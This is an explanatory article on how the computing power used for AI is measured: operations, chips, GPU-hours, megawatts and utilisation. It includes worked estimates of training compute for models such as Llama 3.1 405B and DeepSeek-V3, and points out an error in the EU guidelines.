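# Measuring computing power for AI: operations, chips, energy and hash rate

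## What the different units measure

Computing power for AI, or "compute", means the arithmetic that machines do to build and run AI models. People also use the word for the machines' capacity to do that arithmetic, and they often confuse the two senses. Companies report their computing power in chips and megawatts, researchers estimate operations, and lawmakers have written limits both in operations and in operations per second. Unlike miles and kilometres, most of these units have no fixed conversion rate. Converting between them requires a fact about the machine or how its owner ran it, and a wrong guess at that fact can change the answer severalfold.

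### One cluster, five descriptions

On 5 November 2026, Meta's data centre at Aiken held about 58,300 of Nvidia's B300 AI chips and had 129 megawatts of power, according to *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log by the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The log also lists the site's computing power as 147,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning it has the same peak speed as 147,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Epoch AI takes the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which puts the whole site's peak at about 2.9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second.

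| Description | Aiken | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 58,300 | Equipment |
| Peak FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) | 2.9 × 10^20, at 8 bits | Speed |
| Megawatts | 129 | Power |
| GPU-hours in 30 days | 42 million | Equipment multiplied by time |
| FLOP (floating-point operations) in 30 days | About 3 × 10^26 | Work |

The GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the 720 hours in 30 days. No chip runs at its peak for a month, so the last row assumes that the site reached 40% of its peak, the middle of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical for large training runs. It also assumes that the site did 8-bit work throughout.

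If Meta had left the site idle for those 30 days, the number of chips, their peak speed and the megawatts of capacity would be the same, but the total FLOP would be zero. The GPU-hours would depend on whether the count includes chips that were reserved but not used. If Meta had instead replaced every B300 with an H100, the chip count and GPU-hours would not change, but the peak speed would fall by a factor of 2.5.

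The chip count and the megawatts are probably not independent measurements, so agreement between them may not confirm either figure. Before the latest delivery, the same log listed Aiken at 31,100 chips and 69 megawatts, and both snapshots come to 2.2 kilowatts per chip. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), where the organisation knows the chips, it multiplies their number by the power that each chip's server draws, and elsewhere it infers power from the cooling equipment visible on site.

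### Work, speed, equipment, power and energy

Work is a count of operations performed. One FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication. A hash, the unit of work in Bitcoin mining, is one run of a fixed scrambling calculation that uses no floating-point arithmetic.

Speed is work per second, measured in FLOP/s for AI chips and in hashes per second (the hash rate) for Bitcoin machines. A stated speed may be a peak, which the maker calculates from the design, or a measurement, and the two can rank machines differently. TOP500 (2026) ranks supercomputers by their measured speed on a standard problem. It puts China's LineShine first at 2,198 petaflop/s, where one petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, ahead of the American machine El Capitan at 1,809. El Capitan has the higher peak, at 2,821 petaflop/s compared with 2,736 for LineShine.

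Chip counts measure equipment, and announcements often give no other figure. In October 2026, Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale* repeated Nvidia and Oracle's statement that OpenAI had trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on "more than 100,000" Nvidia Blackwell chips. That isn't enough to calculate Astra's training compute, because the statement omits how long the training took, which Blackwell chip OpenAI used, and how the machines' time was divided between training the model and answering users.

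A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU (graphics processing unit), the most common kind of AI chip. The unit counts chips and time but not the chips' speed. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, a US government computing centre, sells time on its new Lux machine by the node-hour, where a node is a server with eight AMD chips. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. A customer can use 400 nodes for eighteen days or about 40 nodes for six months. The chips could do the same total work either way, but about ten times faster with 400 nodes. Chips from ten years ago would perform far fewer operations in the same number of GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out this weakness of the unit.

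Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A computer's power draw doesn't determine its speed. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) lists Aurora, in the United States, at 1.012 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a thousand petaflop/s) and JUPITER, in Germany, at 1.0 exaflop/s. Their measured speeds are nearly the same, but Aurora draws 38.7 megawatts and JUPITER draws 15.8.

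Power figures for data centres also differ in what they measure. IT power covers only the computing equipment. Facility power includes cooling and other overhead, and is 20–50% higher according to Epoch AI. Both figures usually describe capacity, the most a site can draw. Average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because chips are sometimes idle or under maintenance. Someone who mistakes facility capacity for the chips' average draw could easily overstate it by a factor of two.

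Energy is power added up over time, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. "Megawatts per hour" in news stories is nearly always a mistake for megawatts or megawatt-hours.

### The two identities

Two equations connect these quantities, and most compute estimates come down to one or the other:

work = peak speed × utilisation × time

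energy = power × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. It has no unit, so multiplying peak speed in FLOP/s by utilisation and by time in seconds gives a total in FLOP. Forgetting to convert the time to seconds (86,400 per day) is a common mistake and gives absurd answers.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week, or 604,800 seconds, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. They leave out utilisation to keep the example simple. At 40% utilisation, the same chip would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

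Peak speed and utilisation must also refer to the same kind of arithmetic. The H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is half its peak on 8-bit numbers, so a run that reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of the 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40% would give twice the correct speed.

The power in the energy equation has to be the average draw. Aiken would use about 93 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days if it drew its full 129 megawatts, and 56 to 74 million at 60–80% of capacity.

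| Unit | What it counts | What must be known to convert it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Operations done | To GPU-hours: the chip's peak speed at the precision in use, and utilisation |
| Petaflop/s-day | Operations done | To FLOP: nothing, multiply by 8.64 × 10^19 |
| FLOP/s | Operations per second | To FLOP: running time, and utilisation if the speed is a peak |
| Hash | Attempts at Bitcoin's calculation | To hashes per second: running time. To FLOP: no valid conversion |
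| Chips | Pieces of equipment | To peak FLOP/s: the exact chip and the precision |
| H100-equivalents | Equipment, weighted by peak speed | To peak FLOP/s: the precision behind the comparison |
| GPU-hours | Equipment multiplied by time | To FLOP: the exact chip, the precision and utilisation |
| Watts, megawatts | Rate of energy use | To energy: average draw and time. To chips: power per chip, with its share of the server and, for facility power, of the cooling |
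| Joules, kilowatt-hours | Energy used | To FLOP: the operations per joule that the hardware achieved on that workload |

### Floating-point numbers and what AI chips do with them

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It has a sign, some digits, and an exponent that sets where the point goes, so the same few bits can hold either a tiny fraction or an enormous number. Its precision is the total number of bits it uses. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, while four bits allow only 16. Neural networks can still work with a lot of rounding, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second.

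Numerical precision has a large effect on headline figures. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility rates Lux at 317 petaflop/s on 64-bit numbers, the usual choice for scientific simulation, at 20 exaflop/s on 8-bit numbers and at 40 exaflop/s on 4-bit numbers. The highest rating is 126 times the lowest, on the same hardware. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reported that Lux then entered the TOP500 in fourteenth place with a measured 64-bit speed of 221 petaflop/s, about a sixth of its older neighbour Frontier's. A writer could honestly call Lux either a 40-exaflop/s machine or a 0.22-exaflop/s machine, so a FLOP/s figure is close to useless unless the precision is given with it.

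Counts of operations usually ignore numerical precision. Epoch AI, for example, doesn't adjust for it in its database of AI models, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. This keeps the counting simple, but it hides the fact that the 16-bit operation is less precise.

An AI chip is a processor with many small arithmetic units that work in parallel, mostly to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply two matrices, the chip computes each entry of the result by multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the products. If the row has k numbers, each entry takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions, or roughly 2k operations. A result with m rows and n columns therefore takes about 2 × m × n × k FLOP, which is two billion for two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. No entry depends on any other,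 so thousands of arithmetic units can work on different entries at the same time.

This operation dominates because a layer of a neural network mostly computes weighted sums of its inputs, one for each output. The weights are the model's parameters, which training adjusts. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights and takes about 8.4 million FLOP to process one piece of text. The model's other steps add few operations but can take a lot of time. The blog guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* attributes this to memory, because the chip spends much of its time in those steps waiting for data. This is one reason utilisation falls so far below 100%.

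A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the computer repeatedly runs tokens through the model, compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and training compute is the total number of operations for the whole process. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Each token takes fewer operations in inference than in training because the parameters stay fixed, but the total keeps growing for as long as people use the model. One data centre can do both training and inference, so its capacity does not indicate the size of any single training run.

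### Notation

The abbreviations are used inconsistently. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* sets out one common convention, in which "FLOPs" with a small s is a count of operations and "FLOPS" with a capital S is a speed. In the guide, an H100 at its 16-bit peak does 3.56 "ExaFLOPs" in an hour, which is a count. Oak Ridge rates Lux at 40 "ExaFLOPS", a speed, but on the same page credits Frontier with reaching 1 "ExaFLOP", also a speed. The distinction also disappears in text set in all capitals. Heim and Koessler prefer "FLOP" for the count, singular and plural, and "FLOP/s" for the speed, which is much safer.

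When a source doesn't make clear whether a figure is a count of operations or a speed, the size of the figure usually shows which it is. OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, is among the largest in the world, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts it at 1.019 million H100-equivalents, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits. A machine with a speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would be about 50,000 times as fast. So if an article says that a company trained a model with "10^26 FLOPS", the writer means a count of operations.

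Matrix multiplication pairs each multiplication with an addition, and chips carry out the pair, called a multiply-add, as a single instruction. Some authors, and some of the software tools that measure a program's operations, count a multiply-add as one operation. Chip makers count it as two in their speed ratings, and Epoch AI does the same for training runs. Both conventions are valid, but mixing them causes errors. A run of 10^24 multiply-adds is a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so dividing the smaller number by a chip maker's speed gives half the correct running time.

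Older papers often give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day (86,400 seconds) at a steady 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Despite its name, the unit measures work, not speed, just as a kilowatt-hour measures energy. Epoch AI rounds it to 10^20 FLOP, which is about 16% too high. The rounding hardly matters for a rough estimate, but it could misclassify a training run that is close to a legal limit.

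## Counting operations from a model's design

If a developer publishes a language model's size and the amount of text it trained on, an outsider can estimate its training compute with one multiplication:

training compute (in FLOP) = 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers usually write the rule for estimating training compute as C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rule needs no information about chips, running time or utilisation. For an ordinary model trained on short texts, it usually comes within about 10% of a detailed count. But it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, mostly because people enter the wrong number of parameters or tokens.

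### Where the six comes from

The usual reference for the rule is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which derives it for the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. When a token goes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. This forward pass therefore takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters.

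The backward pass then calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. It starts from the error in the prediction and goes through the layers in reverse, with two matrix multiplications at each layer. One gives the effect of each weight on the error, which determines how the weight should change. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs on the error. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so this result is used to continue the calculation there. Each multiplication takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, as Epoch AI explains, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations and the total is about 6N.

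The layer in the earlier example, with 4.2 million weights, needs 8.4 million operations per token for the forward pass and twice as many, 16.8 million, for the backward pass. The total is 25.2 million, or six per weight.

The rule leaves out the operations that adjust the parameters. This adjustment happens once per batch of tokens, and Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for its largest Llama 3 model, so it adds very few operations per token. The rule also leaves out small steps such as rescaling numbers between layers. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software, reports that all these steps contribute a negligible number of operations.

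D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats, so it can be much larger than the dataset. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained 164 times on 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Using 61 billion for D would make the result 164 times too small.

The table that turns each input token into a list of numbers contains parameters, but looking up a row takes no arithmetic, so a strict count of N excludes them. Excluding them makes less difference in large models. In Llama 3.1 405B the table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, half a per cent of the model, but in a small model with a large vocabulary it can hold a substantial share.

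The rule also assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. Many image networks apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, so one parameter takes part in thousands of multiplications. For those networks, Epoch AI counts connections instead of parameters.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It is no longer a leading model, but its parameter count (405 billion) and number of training tokens (15.6 trillion) are public.

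6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The agreement between this figure and the rule's estimate is weak evidence for the rule, because Meta may have used the rule to calculate its budget.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model such as Llama uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, in most of its layers. A small router sends each token through only a few of them. The unused experts add no operations for that token, so N must be the number of active parameters.

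DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives layer-by-layer figures that can be used to check the active count. Fifty-eight of the model's 61 layers each contain 257 experts of 44 million parameters. In each of these layers, a token passes through eight experts that the router picks and one that every token uses, which together have 396 million parameters. Attention and the router bring the active parameters to 585 million per layer, or 33.9 billion across the 58 layers. Adding the three ordinary layers and the output matrix gives 36.6 billion, or 37.6 billion with the input table.

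DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, 18 times the correct figure. The model would then seem to have needed more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, when it actually needed less than a tenth as much.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, gives 250 billion training operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, while the rule gives 222 billion. Most of the difference is probably attention, which the rule omits. At 250 billion operations per token, the whole run would take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But the paper also gives 394 billion operations per token for Qwen-72B, a dense model, where the rule gives 432 billion. Omitted steps can't explain a figure below the rule's, so DeepSeek's counting must differ in some other way too.

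### Long texts

Attention lets each token in a transformer use information from earlier tokens. In each layer, the model compares a list of numbers for the current token with a list for each earlier token to get a relevance score for each one. It then adds up another set of lists, weighted by those scores. These steps multiply computed values together and use no parameters, so 6ND does not count them.

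Their cost depends on the context length n, which is the number of tokens the model handles together, and on the model's width d, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. Scoring one earlier token takes about 2d operations, and adding its weighted list takes another 2d. An average token has n/2 tokens before it, so attention costs about 2nd operations per token in each layer. With L layers, the forward pass becomes:

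2N + 2Lnd

A standard transformer layer has four d × d matrices for attention and two d × 4d matrices for the rest, or 12d² parameters in all. So N is 12Ld², and the parameter term 2N is 24Ld². Dividing the attention term by the parameter term leaves a simple ratio:

attention ÷ parameter term = n ÷ 12d

For both terms, the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the ratio is the same for training. Attention takes as many operations as everything else when the context reaches 12 times the width. Kaplan and colleagues left attention out of their estimate because their models' widths were far above a twelfth of their contexts, which were mostly 1,024 tokens.

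Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the two terms are equal at about 197,000 tokens. Meta trained it mainly on sequences of 8,192 tokens (8K) and later on sequences of 131,072 (128K).

| Context length | Parameter term, FLOP per training token | Attention term | Total | Attention added to 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2.43 × 10^12 | 0.10 × 10^12 | 2.53 × 10^12 | 4% |
| 131,072 | 2.43 × 10^12 | 1.62 × 10^12 | 4.05 × 10^12 | 67% |

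The effect on the whole run depends on the share of tokens that came from long sequences, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put at about 5% in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. Weighting the two rows by that share adds 7% to the simple estimate and gives 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP. Their more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

Small models are narrower, so attention makes up a significant share of their operations at shorter sequence lengths. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model that *ForgeTrain* describes, it accounts for 18.8% of all operations at 4,096 tokens.

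Some papers count twice as many attention operations for the same design. *KV-Pipe* (2026), for example, gives 4nd per layer instead of 2nd, because it pairs every token with all n tokens, including later ones that a language model cannot attend to. Simple software computes those extra pairs and discards the results, while better software skips many of them. With the full count, attention equals the parameter term when n is six times the model's width.

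Using the full context length can also overstate the number of operations. Developers often pack several short documents into one long sequence, and Meta blocked attention between them. If the software skips the blocked pairs of tokens, the count depends on the length of each document instead.

Newer designs need their own formulas. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts operations for several of them. In GLM-5, each token attends to only the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant, although a smaller component still scores all of them. Two other models in the paper use full attention in only a quarter of their layers. For any of these models, 2Lnd would greatly overstate the number of attention operations at long contexts.

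### An error in the European guidelines

The European Commission's guidelines recommend estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens for some "dense large language models". Under footnote 13, a model is "large" if it has far more parameters than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. According to the footnote, this ensures that the context-dependent part of the compute is negligible.

The derivation compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's width, but the footnote uses the number of parameters instead of the width. This is almost certainly a drafting error, since the guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, and their paper gives the correct condition.

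As written, the test excludes almost no models. One twelfth of 131,072 tokens is about 10,900, so even a model with a million parameters would pass. Llama 3.1 405B passes by a factor of 37 million, yet attention adds 67% to its operations at that length. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version, with a width of 4,096, also passes, though its attention would take more than twice as many operations as the parameter term.

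The practical harm is probably small so far. The guidelines aren't binding, and they separately call for estimates accurate to within 30%. For a standard transformer, leaving out attention alone uses up that margin once the typical context exceeds 3.6 times the model's width, or about 59,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer who trains mostly on longer texts should add the attention term regardless of the footnote.

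### A test on an open model

The developers of Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, published its design, data and training code. Their paper, *Apertus* (2025), gives a total of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens with a context of 4,096, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% less.

Counting operations from the model's published dimensions explains the gap. The model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Excluding the input table, its matrices hold 69.5 billion parameters, which gives 6.26 × 10^24 FLOP. Attention adds 0.48 × 10^24 if every token is paired with all 4,096 others, as in the developers' script, and the sum of 6.74 × 10^24 exactly matches the published total. Counting only the pairs that the model may use lowers the sum to 6.50 × 10^24, and the simple rule falls just 3% short of that.

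The rule is probably less accurate for the model's successor. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers trained the 70B model on roughly 2 trillion more tokens, which adds about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule. They also extended its context to 262,144 tokens, and at that length attention requires about 2.5 times as many FLOP as the parameter term. The actual increase depends on how many of the new tokens came from long texts.

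Published totals for the same model also vary because of differences like these. *UberWeb* (2026) uses 6ND and lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10^23, or 31% more. Counting full attention at 8,192 tokens would add 27% to the lower figure, which would account for most of the gap.

*Scaling with Collapse* lists Qwen2.5-14B at 8.58 × 10^24 FLOP, but multiplying 6 by the model's 14 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens gives 1.5 × 10^24. Attention could explain a gap of nearly six times only if most of the training texts were extremely long. The higher figure is not safe to reuse without knowing how it was calculated.

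### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from existing text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Counting only the tokens in the final training batches leaves out the operations the model used to write the answers.

Writing a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter. The software stores its results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process the whole answer again for each new one. Training on a token takes the usual 6. If the model generates G tokens and trains on T of them, the cost is:

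C = 2NG + 6NT

Suppose a developer gives a model of DeepSeek-V3's size 100,000 problems. The model writes 16 answers to each, averaging 10,000 tokens per answer, and the developer trains on only the best four.

| Step | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing all 16 answers | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1.18 × 10^21 |
| Training on the best four | 4 × 10^9 | 0.89 × 10^21 |
| Total | | 2.07 × 10^21 |

Applying 6ND to the tokens in the training batches would count only 43% of the total. Generating the discarded answers alone took as many operations as the training. In general, the total per trained token is 8N operations if the developer keeps every answer, 14N if it keeps a quarter, and 26N if it keeps a tenth. Each further training pass over the same answers adds another 6N.

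The formula leaves out the operations for processing the problems, which are another 2N per token, and the attention term, which can be large for long answers. It also leaves out any other models involved, such as a reward model, which processes each answer in full to score it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts about 2 operations per reward-model parameter for each token. If the reward model in the example were as large as the model in training, scoring all 16 answers would add 1.18 × 10^21 FLOP. Some methods also train a critic, a model that predicts the scores, and this takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, as training any model does.

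Generation usually takes a larger share of the chips' time than of the operations, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

### Recomputation and software counters

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which engineers call activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* explains that this raises the total from 6N to about 8N operations per token, or about a third more.

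The same run therefore has two valid totals: the operations that the mathematics of training requires (model operations) and those that the chips carry out (hardware operations). A run of Llama 3.1 405B's size with full recomputation would have 3.8 × 10^25 model operations and 5.1 × 10^25 hardware operations. Training compute normally means model operations, and the European Commission allows developers to leave recomputation out.

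Fast attention software nearly always recomputes some values. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) puts the backward pass of its attention program at 2.5 times the operations of the forward pass, including 0.5 for recomputation. The hardware therefore performs 3.5 times the forward pass's operations in total, compared with 3 times in a count from the model's design, which excludes recomputation.

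Developers who have the training code can count operations with software. PyTorch, the most common library for training neural networks, includes a tool called FlopCounterMode. When a developer runs one training step with it switched on, the tool intercepts each operation as the program calls it, reads the sizes of the matrices, applies a formula such as 2 × m × n × k and adds up the results. It has formulas for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, and it counts an operation without a formula as zero. This makes no difference for most small operations, but the total may leave out a large matrix multiplication if a team has written its own fast routine for it. The total does include recomputed operations, because the program runs them again.

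Epoch AI has found that such counters can both overcount and undercount, and it advises caution with them in general. A simple check is to divide the counter's total by the number of tokens in the step and then by the number of active parameters. With short texts, the answer should be slightly above 6. An answer near 8 suggests recomputation, and one near 3 suggests that the counter treats a multiply-add as one operation. If the answer is near 2, the counter has probably included only the forward pass.

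## Estimating operations from chips and running time

When a developer keeps a model's size and training data secret, outsiders can still estimate its training compute from the hardware. The formula is the earlier equation for work, multiplied by the number of chips:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

If the developer publishes GPU-hours, multiplying them by 3,600 replaces the first two terms.

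Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, as an example. OpenAI said that the model took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days' use of a single Nvidia V100 chip. It didn't give the precision, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, the likely choice for a large company in 2020. The V100's peak at that precision is 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI also assumed 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

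Only the 2,500 V100-days came from OpenAI. The other two inputs are guesses about how OpenAI used the chips, and guesses like these cause most of the error in such estimates.

### Where the inputs come from

Chip counts come from technical papers and company announcements, which often describe the whole cluster rather than the part that trained the model. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B had 24,576 H100s, but the training run used at most 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. An estimate based on the whole cluster would be at least 50% too high.

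Erben, Negele and colleagues report that training runs for leading models usually last two to four months. Elapsed time includes interruptions, but developers often measure utilisation only while training is running normally. Combining elapsed time with such a utilisation figure overestimates the number of operations unless the lost time is subtracted first.

The peak speed comes from the chip maker's datasheet, but one product name can cover several versions with different peaks. The H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot has a 16-bit peak of about 756 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 989 trillion for the version in large training clusters. If a paper doesn't name the version, Epoch AI recommends assuming the one with fast links between chips.

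Utilisation is the hardest input to find. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues give a range of 20–60% for language models, while Epoch AI gives 30–50%.

### Two traps in the peak figure

The H100 has at least four peak speeds that someone could plausibly put into the formula:

| Precision | Ordinary peak, trillion FLOP/s | "Sparse" peak, trillion FLOP/s |
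|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The correct row depends on the precision of the training run. When a paper doesn't state it, Epoch AI assumes 32-bit numbers for models from before 2019 and 16-bit numbers for later models from large companies. Missing details can matter a lot for small academic models. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, but its paper doesn't report the precision or whether the training used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

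The sparse column applies only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip can then skip the multiplications by zero, but its maker still counts them, which doubles the rating. Large training runs don't normally use this pattern, and Epoch AI considers the sparse rating relevant only to inference. Nvidia's datasheets mark the sparse rating with an asterisk, which is easy to lose when someone copies the number into a spreadsheet.

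The H100's peak is 1,979 teraFLOP/s for both sparse 16-bit and ordinary 8-bit operations, so a reader can't tell from that number alone whether an author has made either of these mistakes.

### Model utilisation and hardware utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into model operations. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also counts recomputed operations.

Suppose a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s performs 400 trillion operations per second, and the software recomputes the whole forward pass. Each token takes 8 operations per parameter instead of 6, so only 300 trillion of the 400 trillion are model operations. HFU is 40% and MFU is 30%. MFU is the correct figure for the formula, because training compute normally excludes recomputation.

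Papers don't always state which one they use. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) had to convert results from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, because the developers' formula for running time assumes 8 operations per parameter per token. The paper also calculates MFU for Meta's LLaMA 65B, and its method works for any model whose developer reports training speed in tokens:

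MFU = tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

Meta reported that each A100 processed 380 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter, a model with 65 billion parameters requires 3.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Each chip therefore performed about 148 trillion model operations per second, or 47.5% of its peak of 312 trillion per second. The paper gives 49.46%, and the difference is due to attention.

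MFU also depends on how people count attention operations. In its benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 × 10^12 FLOP per token. This is close to the total from pairing every token with all the others. Counting only the pairs that the model may use gives 2.53 × 10^12 FLOP per token, which would lower a reported MFU of 43% to 41% at the same chip speed.

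Monitoring software reports a different "GPU utilisation", the share of time the chip was running any program. It can be 100% while the chip runs at only 40% of its peak speed, so it doesn't belong in the formula.

### Utilisation in practice

Utilisation has not risen steadily over time. Epoch AI cites 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, which followed soon after. Meta reported the following figures for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024:

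| Chips | Sequence length, tokens | Model FLOP/s per chip | MFU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 trillion | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 trillion | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 trillion | 38% |

Utilisation fell slightly when Meta doubled the number of chips, because each group of chips then processed a smaller share of the batch. Throughput also varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because higher temperatures around midday affected the chips' clock speeds. Meta didn't need to recompute activations with sequences of 8,192 tokens, so MFU and HFU should be nearly the same for most of the run.

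There is much less evidence for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that frontier developers have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years. Epoch AI assumed 20–60% for its projections, based on historical data.

Nvidia's benchmark percentages for Llama 3.1 405B are similar to Meta's but not directly comparable. In short tests on H100s, Nvidia reports 42.83% of peak at the largest scale, while another version of the same instructions gives 38.87%. The reported throughput fits the size of the cluster only if Nvidia divided by the 8-bit peak, whereas Meta used the 16-bit peak. In the 576-chip test, each chip performed about 860 trillion model operations per second, which is 44% of the 8-bit peak, 87% of the 16-bit peak, and more than twice the speed of Meta's chips in the real 16-bit run. A benchmark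 that lasts a few minutes also avoids most of the breakdowns and maintenance of a run that lasts months.

### Checking Llama 3.1 405B

The model card Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* covers all three sizes of the model and lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest. At the 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed:

(3.084 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

The model's design implies a count of 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a utilisation of 35%. This is below the 38–43% that Meta reported, so either the operation count or the number of hours is inaccurate.

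Attention explains part of the gap. The more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP includes it and raises the implied utilisation to 37%.

Lost time probably explains most of the remaining difference. At the reported 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the operations in the detailed count would take 28.2 million chip-hours, or 91% of the hours on the model card. This is consistent with Meta's paper, in which Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

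The other 9% of the hours are harder to explain. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours, but Erben, Negele and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Maintenance and restarts may have taken more time. The model card also doesn't specify whether its hours include fine-tuning after the main run.

This check is also not fully independent, because Meta's MFU depends on Meta's own count of operations. Meta calculates MFU by multiplying the operations per token by the number of tokens processed per second, then dividing by the GPUs' peak speed. Multiplying the GPU-hours by peak speed and MFU can therefore reveal a mistake in the hours or the token count, but if Meta had miscounted the operations per token, both methods would contain the same error.

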